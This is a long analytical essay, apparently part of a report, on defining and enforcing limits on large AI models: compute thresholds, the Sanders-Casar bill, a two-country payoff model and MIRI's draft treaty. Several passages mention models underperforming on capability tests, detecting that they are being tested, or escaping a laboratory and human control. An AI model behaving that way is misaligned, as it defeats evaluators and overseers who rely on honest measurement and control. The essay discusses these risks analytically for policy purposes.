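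Developers of specialised models might gain if regulation imposed costs only on developers of general models. But many of them build on a general model from a large company, which could pass its costs on or use them to justify raising prices. Regulating specialists too lightly is also risky. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that rules aimed only at the creators of general-purpose models may give a "free pass" to companies that adapt them for harmful uses.

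Not regulating also favours some companies over others. Bengio told the committee that without binding rules, responsible companies have to behave as badly as their worst competitors. Compliance costs may therefore be worth accepting if they make models safer, but they are a poor way to stop companies from building large models, because the companies with the largest models can best afford them.

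### What existing laws have changed

The EU's AI Act should provide the best test of whether regulation can make large models not worth building, because its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, 3 per cent is about $2 billion, or eleven days' sales. Losing access to the European market would probably cost much more.

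The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. These early steps began only a few months ago, and a large training project takes longer than that to plan.

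Some evidence suggests that the EU AI Act has affected where companies release models. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta still built the model and offered it elsewhere, so Europeans lost access, but any harm from training the model remained.

The Act may also have affected how developers describe their work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined more than five million records on Hugging Face, including model descriptions, discussions and changes to files. Only about 1,500, or 0.03 per cent, explicitly mentioned the Act. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose, which may be true, since many models on the site are specialised. To show that the Act caused a change, researchers would have to find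 developers who had planned a general model and built a narrower one.

Bengio's later testimony suggests why such cases may be rare. He said that the EU's code of practice asks companies to do "what they were already doing", except that they must now publish reports and the regulator can step in. He said the laws in California and New York follow the same template. Rules that companies already satisfy give them no reason to switch to specialised models. This counts somewhat against his earlier prediction, though that prediction was about a stricter system of permits.

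California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so they can only have influenced developers who were anticipating them. OpenAI and Google both released new flagship general-purpose models in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. These releases are weak evidence about what tougher laws would do, because none of these laws makes a safe general model much more expensive than a specialised one.

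The EU even puts some of its heaviest duties on specialised products. Under the Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, a narrow program that ranks job applicants faces stricter requirements than many general chatbots do. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the rules apply, they may give a developer choosing between a general assistant and a hiring tool a reason to build the assistant.

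## Defining which models are restricted

A restriction can work only if developers and inspectors can tell which models it covers. Legislators could define these models by their number of parameters, their training compute, the range of tasks they can do, their measured capability, or the outcome legislators fear. Developers know the first two before training starts, but they can measure range and capability only when much of the training is done, which is late for a rule meant to stop them from building the model.

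| Test | How to measure it | What it wrongly catches | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Count them | Recommendation systems with huge lookup tables | Small models with very long training | Train a smaller model on more data |
| Training compute | Multiply parameters by tokens, or chips by time and speed | Large weather models | Efficient models, and small ones that learned from large ones | Stop just below the line and compute more for each answer |
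| Breadth of tasks | Score the model on a varied set of tests | Chatbots that do many things badly | A superhuman hacking specialist | Sell a general model as a narrow product |
| Measured capability | Set it difficult or dangerous tasks | Models that only repeat a textbook | Abilities the testers failed to bring out | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
| Feared outcome | Judge whether it could cause a catastrophe | Almost anything, if "could" is read loosely | Any danger that nobody can yet demonstrate | Pay experts to dispute the danger |

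### Size, breadth and capability

The number of parameters is the easiest figure to check but the least informative. Meta has described recommendation systems with up to 12 trillion parameters, most of them in tables with an entry for each user or item, and these systems can't hold a conversation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared two language models that took roughly the same compute to train. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than Gopher, with 280 billion, because it had trained on more than four times as much text. A cap of 100 billion parameters would have banned only the weaker of the two.

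The AI researcher François Chollet objected to size caps in 2023, and his earlier definition of intelligence gives a more basic reason to distrust them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, not how many skills its developers have trained into it. On that view, a size cap mostly limits stored skill. It would allow a small model that learned quickly from a few examples, even if that model were more dangerous than a larger, banned one.

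Training compute is a better guide because it reflects both parameters and data, but it is still easy to manipulate near a limit. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer whose run took 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.1 × 10²⁴ and fall below a limit of 10²⁵. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to report the top of the error range.

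Critics like Gebru object to breadth, but it is hard to measure. Writing letters could be one task or a hundred, depending on whether a complaint and a condolence note count as different tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes an attempt by a large group, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, to measure generality. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. A law could set a limit at 80 per cent, for example, but a system that was perfect at two abilities and useless at the other eight would score only 20 per cent, even if those two were enough to break into a power grid.

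A company could also pass a breadth test by training its model to refuse everything outside one subject. The model would still have its other abilities, and a little more training could make them usable again. Companies could exploit Amnesty's exemption for generative features inside larger products in a similar way.

Measured capability comes closest to what most supporters of restriction care about. But, as Wang and colleagues explain, a general model has no defined task to test, so evaluators usually ask it questions, often multiple-choice, that are supposed to reveal a broad ability such as reasoning. The scores are often weakly related to performance on a real job, because the questions don't resemble what people ask the models to do.

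The test errors that matter most for a ban are underestimates of what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is good evidence that a model can hack, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or that the model detected that it was being tested. A developer who wants to keep a model legal also has a reason not to try very hard to get a high score. An independent tester with full access to the model and permission to train it further would reduce this problem.

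### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a model that is legal under a fixed limit becomes more capable each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the speed of this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is

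C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

With h = 8, this is an eighth of the original amount after two years. The estimate is uncertain, and the range that Ho and colleagues give for h makes a large difference to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Halving time | Compute that matches a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, used scores on many tests and found somewhat faster gains. The pace may have changed since. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the company's use of AI in its research. METR was measuring ability, not training efficiency,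 but if efficiency gains also doubled in speed, the compute developers need would halve every four months and fall to a sixty-fourth after two years.

Algorithmic progress may help small models less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the improvement it could account for came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A very low limit might therefore become outdated more slowly than a high one.

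Extra computation at the time of use weakens the limit further. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem on one attempt in five, and a program can check whether a solution works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The model's parameters and training compute haven't changed, but anyone who can pay for 20 attempts now has a much more capable system. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that developers could often cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using at least ten times as much compute on each answer.

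If the two effects multiply, after two years a developer might match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, an eightieth of the original amount and about a fifth of what Apertus used. This probably overstates the savings for most tasks, because repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answer, and the two effects may overlap. Each answer also takes more compute, which matters to a company with a billion users but hardly at all to someone who wants one very good answer. Aguirre's main cap counts all the compute that goes into an output, including compute at the time of use, so it would limit the second effect but not the first.

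Better training methods weaken a compute limit only if it is meant to restrict capability. A limit meant to save electricity or keep down the price of entering the market still works, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses no more electricity or money than before, however good the resulting model is. This problem is therefore less serious for Gebru and Hao than for Aguirre and Miotti.

### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

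Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Testers take a passage the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. They multiply these probabilities together, take the nth root for a passage of n words, and divide one by the result. For a passage of two words:

- Model A gives the right words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4.
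- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its perplexity is √(2 × 2) = 2.

Model A is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Model B does better on this measure because it is only as uncertain as someone choosing between two.

Perplexity has some advantages over compute as a measure. It falls when training methods improve, so a limit on perplexity would not become outdated the way a compute limit does. It also doesn't require agreement on a list of tasks.

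Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. In the example of the 20 attempts, for instance, the extra tries do not change perplexity, and neither do better tools.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could add a step that flattens the model's probabilities, so that the right word gets 1/4 instead of 1/2 but is still the most likely. Perplexity would double, from 2 to 4, but the model would still choose the same words. Testers could detect a trick this crude but might miss a subtler one.

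Kaplan's last objection is the most worrying. If a limit stopped companies from improving their models' predictions, they would work harder on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the danger of losing control of AI to this kind of training, so the limit could push companies towards the models it was meant to prevent.

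It is also unclear what "human ability" would mean when measured by perplexity. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. Language models passed the human level on this measure years before they could do most people's jobs. Perplexity might still help regulators compare one generation of models with the next, if they also used other tests.

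### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines three of the five tests. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence in two ways. A system meets the first definition if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would permanently ban systems that meet either definition.

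The bill's temporary pause would depend on training compute. Developers would have to stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, and would then need a charter from the department. Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold, while Apertus falls just below it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

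The widest provision deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and they include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six, including inside the company that built it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

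The main definition doesn't specify whether a system has to beat an average adult or the best expert, or who makes the list of tasks. Suppose regulators list 100 tasks, and a system beats the average adult at 60 of them and the best expert at 20. It would be superintelligent if the standard is the average adult, but far from it if the standard is the best expert. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used an even wider definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

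Del Schlangen's article in Reason focuses on the precursors. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. Both abilities are on their list, so by the sponsors' own account, the bill would make it a crime to possess the leading models now in use. Schlangen adds that people could argue about whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

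This criticism seems right, and it may not go far enough. The list could cover programs that search automatically for good training settings, which have existed for years and automate a small part of AI research. It could also cover a poker program, because bluffing deceives humans. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge the developer of a poker program, but a law that depends on their good sense gives honest developers little guidance. The list also makes the charters hard to explain, because if every leading model has at least one forbidden trait, the new department would have hardly any advanced models to approve.

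Sanders and Casar have a partial answer, because the agency described in their summary would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might train a model until it no longer helped with weapons and then apply for a charter. Removing a model's ability to speed up AI research is less plausible, because that research consists largely of programming and mathematics. A model that couldn't speed up the research would probably be a poor programmer in general.

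Supporters could also reply that the bill is meant to cover existing systems. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control. That is a reason to stop new development, which the pause already does, but not to criminalise possessing models that hundreds of millions of people use.

Marcus (2026) responded to the earlier summary in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI. He prefers Aguirre's wording, which would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build stronger systems only after showing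 an independent authority that people could control them.

Aguirre's wording avoids the need to define superintelligence, but its threshold rises with the frontier. Each time the authority approved a stronger system, everyone else could build up to just below that level without approval. If that isn't intended, the law would have to name a date or particular models, and the list would need regular revision.

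Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Schlangen points out that the term appears just once in the existing bill, without a definition. Still, a narrow bill could ban an activity instead of a capability. An inspector can see whether a laboratory lets agents design and train new models without human approval, whereas tests of what a model could do might fail. Legislators would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

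In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted, has the same aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to the fear that powerful systems will escape human control. If the British bill follows ControlAI's plan to prohibit automated AI research, Schlangen's criticism applies to it too, since AI systems already do some of this research. A British court would find it as hard as an American one to decide when help from a machine becomes automation.

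### Banning an outcome

Some proposals avoid technical definitions by forbidding any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that such a ban would fail as law. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) If a system is illegal only because it causes extinction, nobody can prove that a developer broke the law until extinction happens, and by then no court would exist to hear the case. The law has to forbid something that an inspector can find earlier.

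The essay takes nuclear controls as its model. These controls rely on thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The essay offers illustrative equivalents for AI, such as a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

Vague wording worries the lawyer more here than in ordinary criminal law, where a court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible injustice but society survives. Companies' lawyers will also find the limits of any rule, as multinationals do with tax, and a ban that companies avoid 80 per cent of the time might be useless. The essay cites the EU's AI Act as a warning because it forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but mostly allows them to build such systems, and punishes violations with fines.

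The argument is decisive against a ban defined purely by what has happened, but weaker against one defined by risk. Laws punish drunk drivers who hit nobody, and a regulator can refuse to license a reactor that has never melted down. The second definition in the Sanders and Casar bill is also based on risk, since it covers systems able to disempower humanity whether or not they try. But this risk is harder to prove than drunk driving. A jury can hear how much a driver had drunk, while no test reliably shows that a system could overthrow a government, and a developer could always find an expert to deny it.

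The comparison with plutonium is also limited, because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has no fixed relation to danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough to make a bomb, and it still will be in fifty years. Thresholds based on abilities like self-copying would stay relevant longer than compute thresholds, but testing for those abilities is much harder than weighing plutonium.

### Regulating uses instead

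Wang and colleagues would avoid most of these problems by regulating what people do with AI. Lawyers already know what counts as a hiring decision or a loan, and those definitions don't change when training methods improve. Wang and colleagues accept that legislators like compute and model size because both are easy to define and measure, but they want legislators to use such proxies sparingly, after weighing the benefits and looking for alternatives.

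They also give examples of bills whose definitions don't match their rules. New York's A6453-B defined AI broadly enough to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, although its rules against model theft were clearly meant for generative systems. New Mexico's HB 60 covered systems that generate content but required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, a requirement that suits a prediction such as a credit score but makes little sense for generated text such as a poem.

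Regulating how models are used works well when a person or company uses a model in a way that affects someone else. It does less about harms that come from building the model. If an agent escaped from a laboratory during training, no employer or lender would have broken a rule about use. Wang and colleagues want regulation to cover the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, which could include the computers an escaped agent would need or, for a biological weapon, the companies that make DNA to order. This would help, but some of these chains begin with the model itself, and in those cases a technical threshold may be the only limit available in time.

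### Vagueness and controlled drugs

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives the usual answer to complaints about vague definitions. Citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, it argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

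Drug law shows how this can work. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists forbidden drugs by name, and the government can add one without a vote in Congress. In an emergency, it can ban a new drug for two years while it completes the usual review. Chemists responded by slightly altering listed molecules to make drugs that were not on the list. In 1986, Congress extended the ban to drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones in structure and effect, if they are intended for human consumption.

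Those words are about as vague as anything in the superintelligence bill. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a seller of bath salts argued that they were too vague for a criminal law. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the drug was illegal or knew the features that made it so. A vague ban can therefore survive if it doesn't send people to prison for honest mistakes. The Sanders and Casar bill offers less protection because its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, according to Reason. A developer who went ahead knowing that a model might have a forbidden trait could be guilty without knowing that it did. Legislators could fix this by limiting prison to deliberate violations and letting developers ask the regulator for a ruling in advance.

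Some AI laws already allow the threshold to change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless the Parliament or the member states object, and it can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category. A US Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to CongressDocket's summary, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If approval took two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about eightfold in that time.

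A regulator that lowered the limit to keep pace would soon have to regulate much smaller developers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ in about four and a half years to keep restricting the same capability. At the prices assumed earlier, chip rental for a training run costs roughly $14 million at the original limit and $140,000 at the lower one.

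In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest using compute only as a first filter. Developers above a fairly low threshold would notify the regulator and have their models tested, and the results would determine what they could do next. This is a better use of a compute threshold than a ban, because a harmless weather model would pass the tests and only be delayed. The regulator would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, so it would also need the power to require tests of smaller models.

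Drug regulators usually learn about a new substance after people have begun to take it. Banning it then can still prevent most of the harm, because each new dose has to be made and supplied. A model can't be recalled once its parameters are public, and a system that has escaped control might prevent anyone from enforcing a ban. AI regulators would therefore have to change the definition of restricted models before the first dangerous one exists, using forecasts that experts dispute.

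## Enforcing a restriction while others keep building

When people outside a restriction's reach keep building the same models, they weaken some restrictions more than others, depending on the harm each is meant to prevent. If Chile bans large data centres, the ban protects Cerrillos's water even if China keeps building them. A national privacy ban protects people less, because a foreign company can still scrape their posts. A national ban does least against loss of control, since a system that escapes from a foreign laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes at home. The objection that rivals will continue is therefore much stronger against Aguirre and Miotti's arguments than against Gebru's.

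### Two countries, two payoff tables

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each choose whether to build the most advanced models or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both build, the leads cancel out. Building can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's score by 100. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if one country builds and p₂ if both do, with p₂ higher because racing leaves less time for care.

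In the first table the risk is low, with p₁ at 2 per cent and p₂ at 4 per cent. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| **A builds** | 8, −12 | −4, −4 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (8 instead of 0) or builds (−4 instead of −12). The same is true for B, so both build and end up at −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

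Now raise p₁ to 15 per cent and p₂ to 20 per cent.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A builds** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

Building alone no longer benefits a country, because the added risk (−15) outweighs the lead (+10). If B builds, A still prefers to build too (−20 instead of −25), so each country wants to hold back only if it is confident that the other will.

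The change comes when p₁ passes 10 per cent, the value of a lead divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A leader who values a lead at 60 would need to believe the risk is above 60 per cent. On the payoffs used here, Paul Christiano's estimates put the superpowers in the second table. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control, would presumably put them in the first. Both governments have to believe in the danger, because if B thinks the risk is 2 per cent, it will build, and A will then build too.

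In the second table, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep its word. If p₁ is only 11 per cent and p₂ is 16 per cent, A needs to be more than five-sixths sure that B will. Countries that fear the technology less therefore need better inspections to be sure enough to hold back.

In the first table, A does better by 8 if it builds, whatever B does, so A would be tempted to cheat even if it knew that B had stopped. Inspections help in this case only if B can respond. If B detects the cheating early enough to start building again and catch up, A gets −4 instead of 8, so cheating leaves A worse off on average once the chance of such detection exceeds two-thirds. A treaty could therefore hold even between governments that think the risk is low. But this assumes that a few months' lead isn't decisive, and Aguirre doubts this will be true once AI can do AI research.

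### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government behaves as if the second table described its situation. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control.

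The two presidents did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this the next day and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In September the governments had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). None of these agreements limits what either country may train. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

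China's position is mixed. In July, Xi announced a World AI Cooperation Organization and urged countries to keep AI "secure and controllable", but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" (Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026)). He encouraged open-source AI in the same speech (Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026)). A ban on large models would have to stop many of the open-source releases he encouraged.

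The US is trying to win the race by limiting China's access to chips. In November it issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies can't rent computing power there instead. Records of who has which chips would also help treaty inspectors. But export controls give China a reason to make its own chips, and a second supply chain would be harder to monitor. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

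### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In the full report, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China. MIRI's summary of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles, which include these rules:

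| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |
| Making AI chips | Only in monitored factories |
| Research that makes general models much more capable or much cheaper to train | Controlled or forbidden |
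| Leaving the treaty | Twelve months' notice |

The main limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Apertus used about six times as much compute as the draft allows, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. AlphaFold 2 would not even need approval. The treaty body could also authorise some specialised runs, such as those in medicine. A technical organisation would revise the thresholds as training methods improved, and in an emergency its head could change them for up to 30 days.

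An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would govern by unanimous agreement and, among other tasks, approve short-notice inspections. It appears that a government suspected of cheating could therefore block an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft has both countries monitor compliance with their own intelligence agencies and protects whistleblowers.

If milder measures failed, treaty members could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The threat might deter a small country, but it would hardly be credible against a nuclear power, and an attack based on bad intelligence could start a war. MIRI replies that governments that grasp the danger may attack anyway, and the treaty gives them other options first.

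Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI therefore suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then setting up secure channels between officials and announcing large training runs in advance. Limits on training would come later. The incident channel agreed in September resembles one of the early steps, but it doesn't commit either government to the later ones.

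### Models that anyone can already download

No treaty can recall an open-weight model, because its parameters are a file that people can copy. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model at the time. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, the file would be 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

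Running the model is harder. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the whole model takes 18 chips, just above MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster. But newer chips hold more, users who accept slower output can run a model from cheaper memory, and small models run on laptops.

A ban can still stop websites from hosting the files, cloud companies from renting out the models and businesses from building products on them. It can also prevent expensive further training. These measures would greatly reduce ordinary use, but they would hardly affect a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service with its own copy.

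A ban can't take back open-weight models that have already been released, and their abilities are close to the current best. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page uses an index of general ability and also covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of task that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates tests whose questions are public from those that developers can't see.

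| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

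The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers have trained them on the same or similar questions. But the analysis using private tests is older than the others, and the gap may have narrowed since. By Raschka's measure, a worldwide ban adopted on 3 December would have left everyone with models roughly as capable as the best closed models at the start of September.

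How much this matters again depends on the harm. If no published model can take over the world, a ban on stronger ones still prevents nearly all of that danger. The ban comes too late to prevent scams and fake images, which existing models can produce, or to protect people whose personal details a published model has memorised.

A government could at least stop new releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban alone would leave the Chinese models available. These might improve more slowly if their developers could no longer learn from new American models, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

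### Chips, power and buildings

A training run like Grok 4's would be hard to hide. On the assumptions used earlier for chip speed and power, finishing in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips drawing 200 megawatts, as much as 170,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and the local utility knows who is buying the power. The chips are also easy to trace at the source. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

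A smaller run is much less conspicuous.

| Training run completed in 100 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| MIRI's limit, 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A large supermarket uses about 0.4 megawatts. Satellite images would not reveal a training run at MIRI's limit, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were. The lower a government sets the cap, the more it depends on tracking hardware instead of watching buildings. This is a problem for anyone who wants a cap low enough to ban models like Apertus.

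MIRI's limit on clusters shows how such tracking could work. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 100 clusters of that size, costing about $50 million in total, could reach that total in 18 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single machine.

At present, separate clusters can't easily train a large model together because they have to exchange so much data. If they were training a model with 70 billion parameters and needed to exchange a full update of 140 gigabytes, the transfer would take about three seconds over a fast data-centre link and three hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Researchers are reducing how much data the machines need to exchange and how often, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research on distributed training.

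Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks compute limits are impossible to enforce because volunteers could install a program and train a model together. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) pointed out that their gaming computers contain the same kind of chips used to train AI models. Volunteers have already lent their computers to projects that simulate proteins or search for radio signals from aliens. But a campaign large enough to matter would have to recruit in public, so a government could find it even if it couldn't find every participant. A more serious worry is that a state could run distributed training in secret.

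Better algorithms and more efficient chips would also make training harder to detect, because developers would need less hardware and power. A cheater could also train slowly inside a data centre that normally answers users' questions, since the same chips can do both jobs. MIRI's draft therefore requires facilities to prove what their chips are doing, and lets inspectors slow the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical.

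The research itself doesn't require a large building, since a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

### A test ban and a broken promise

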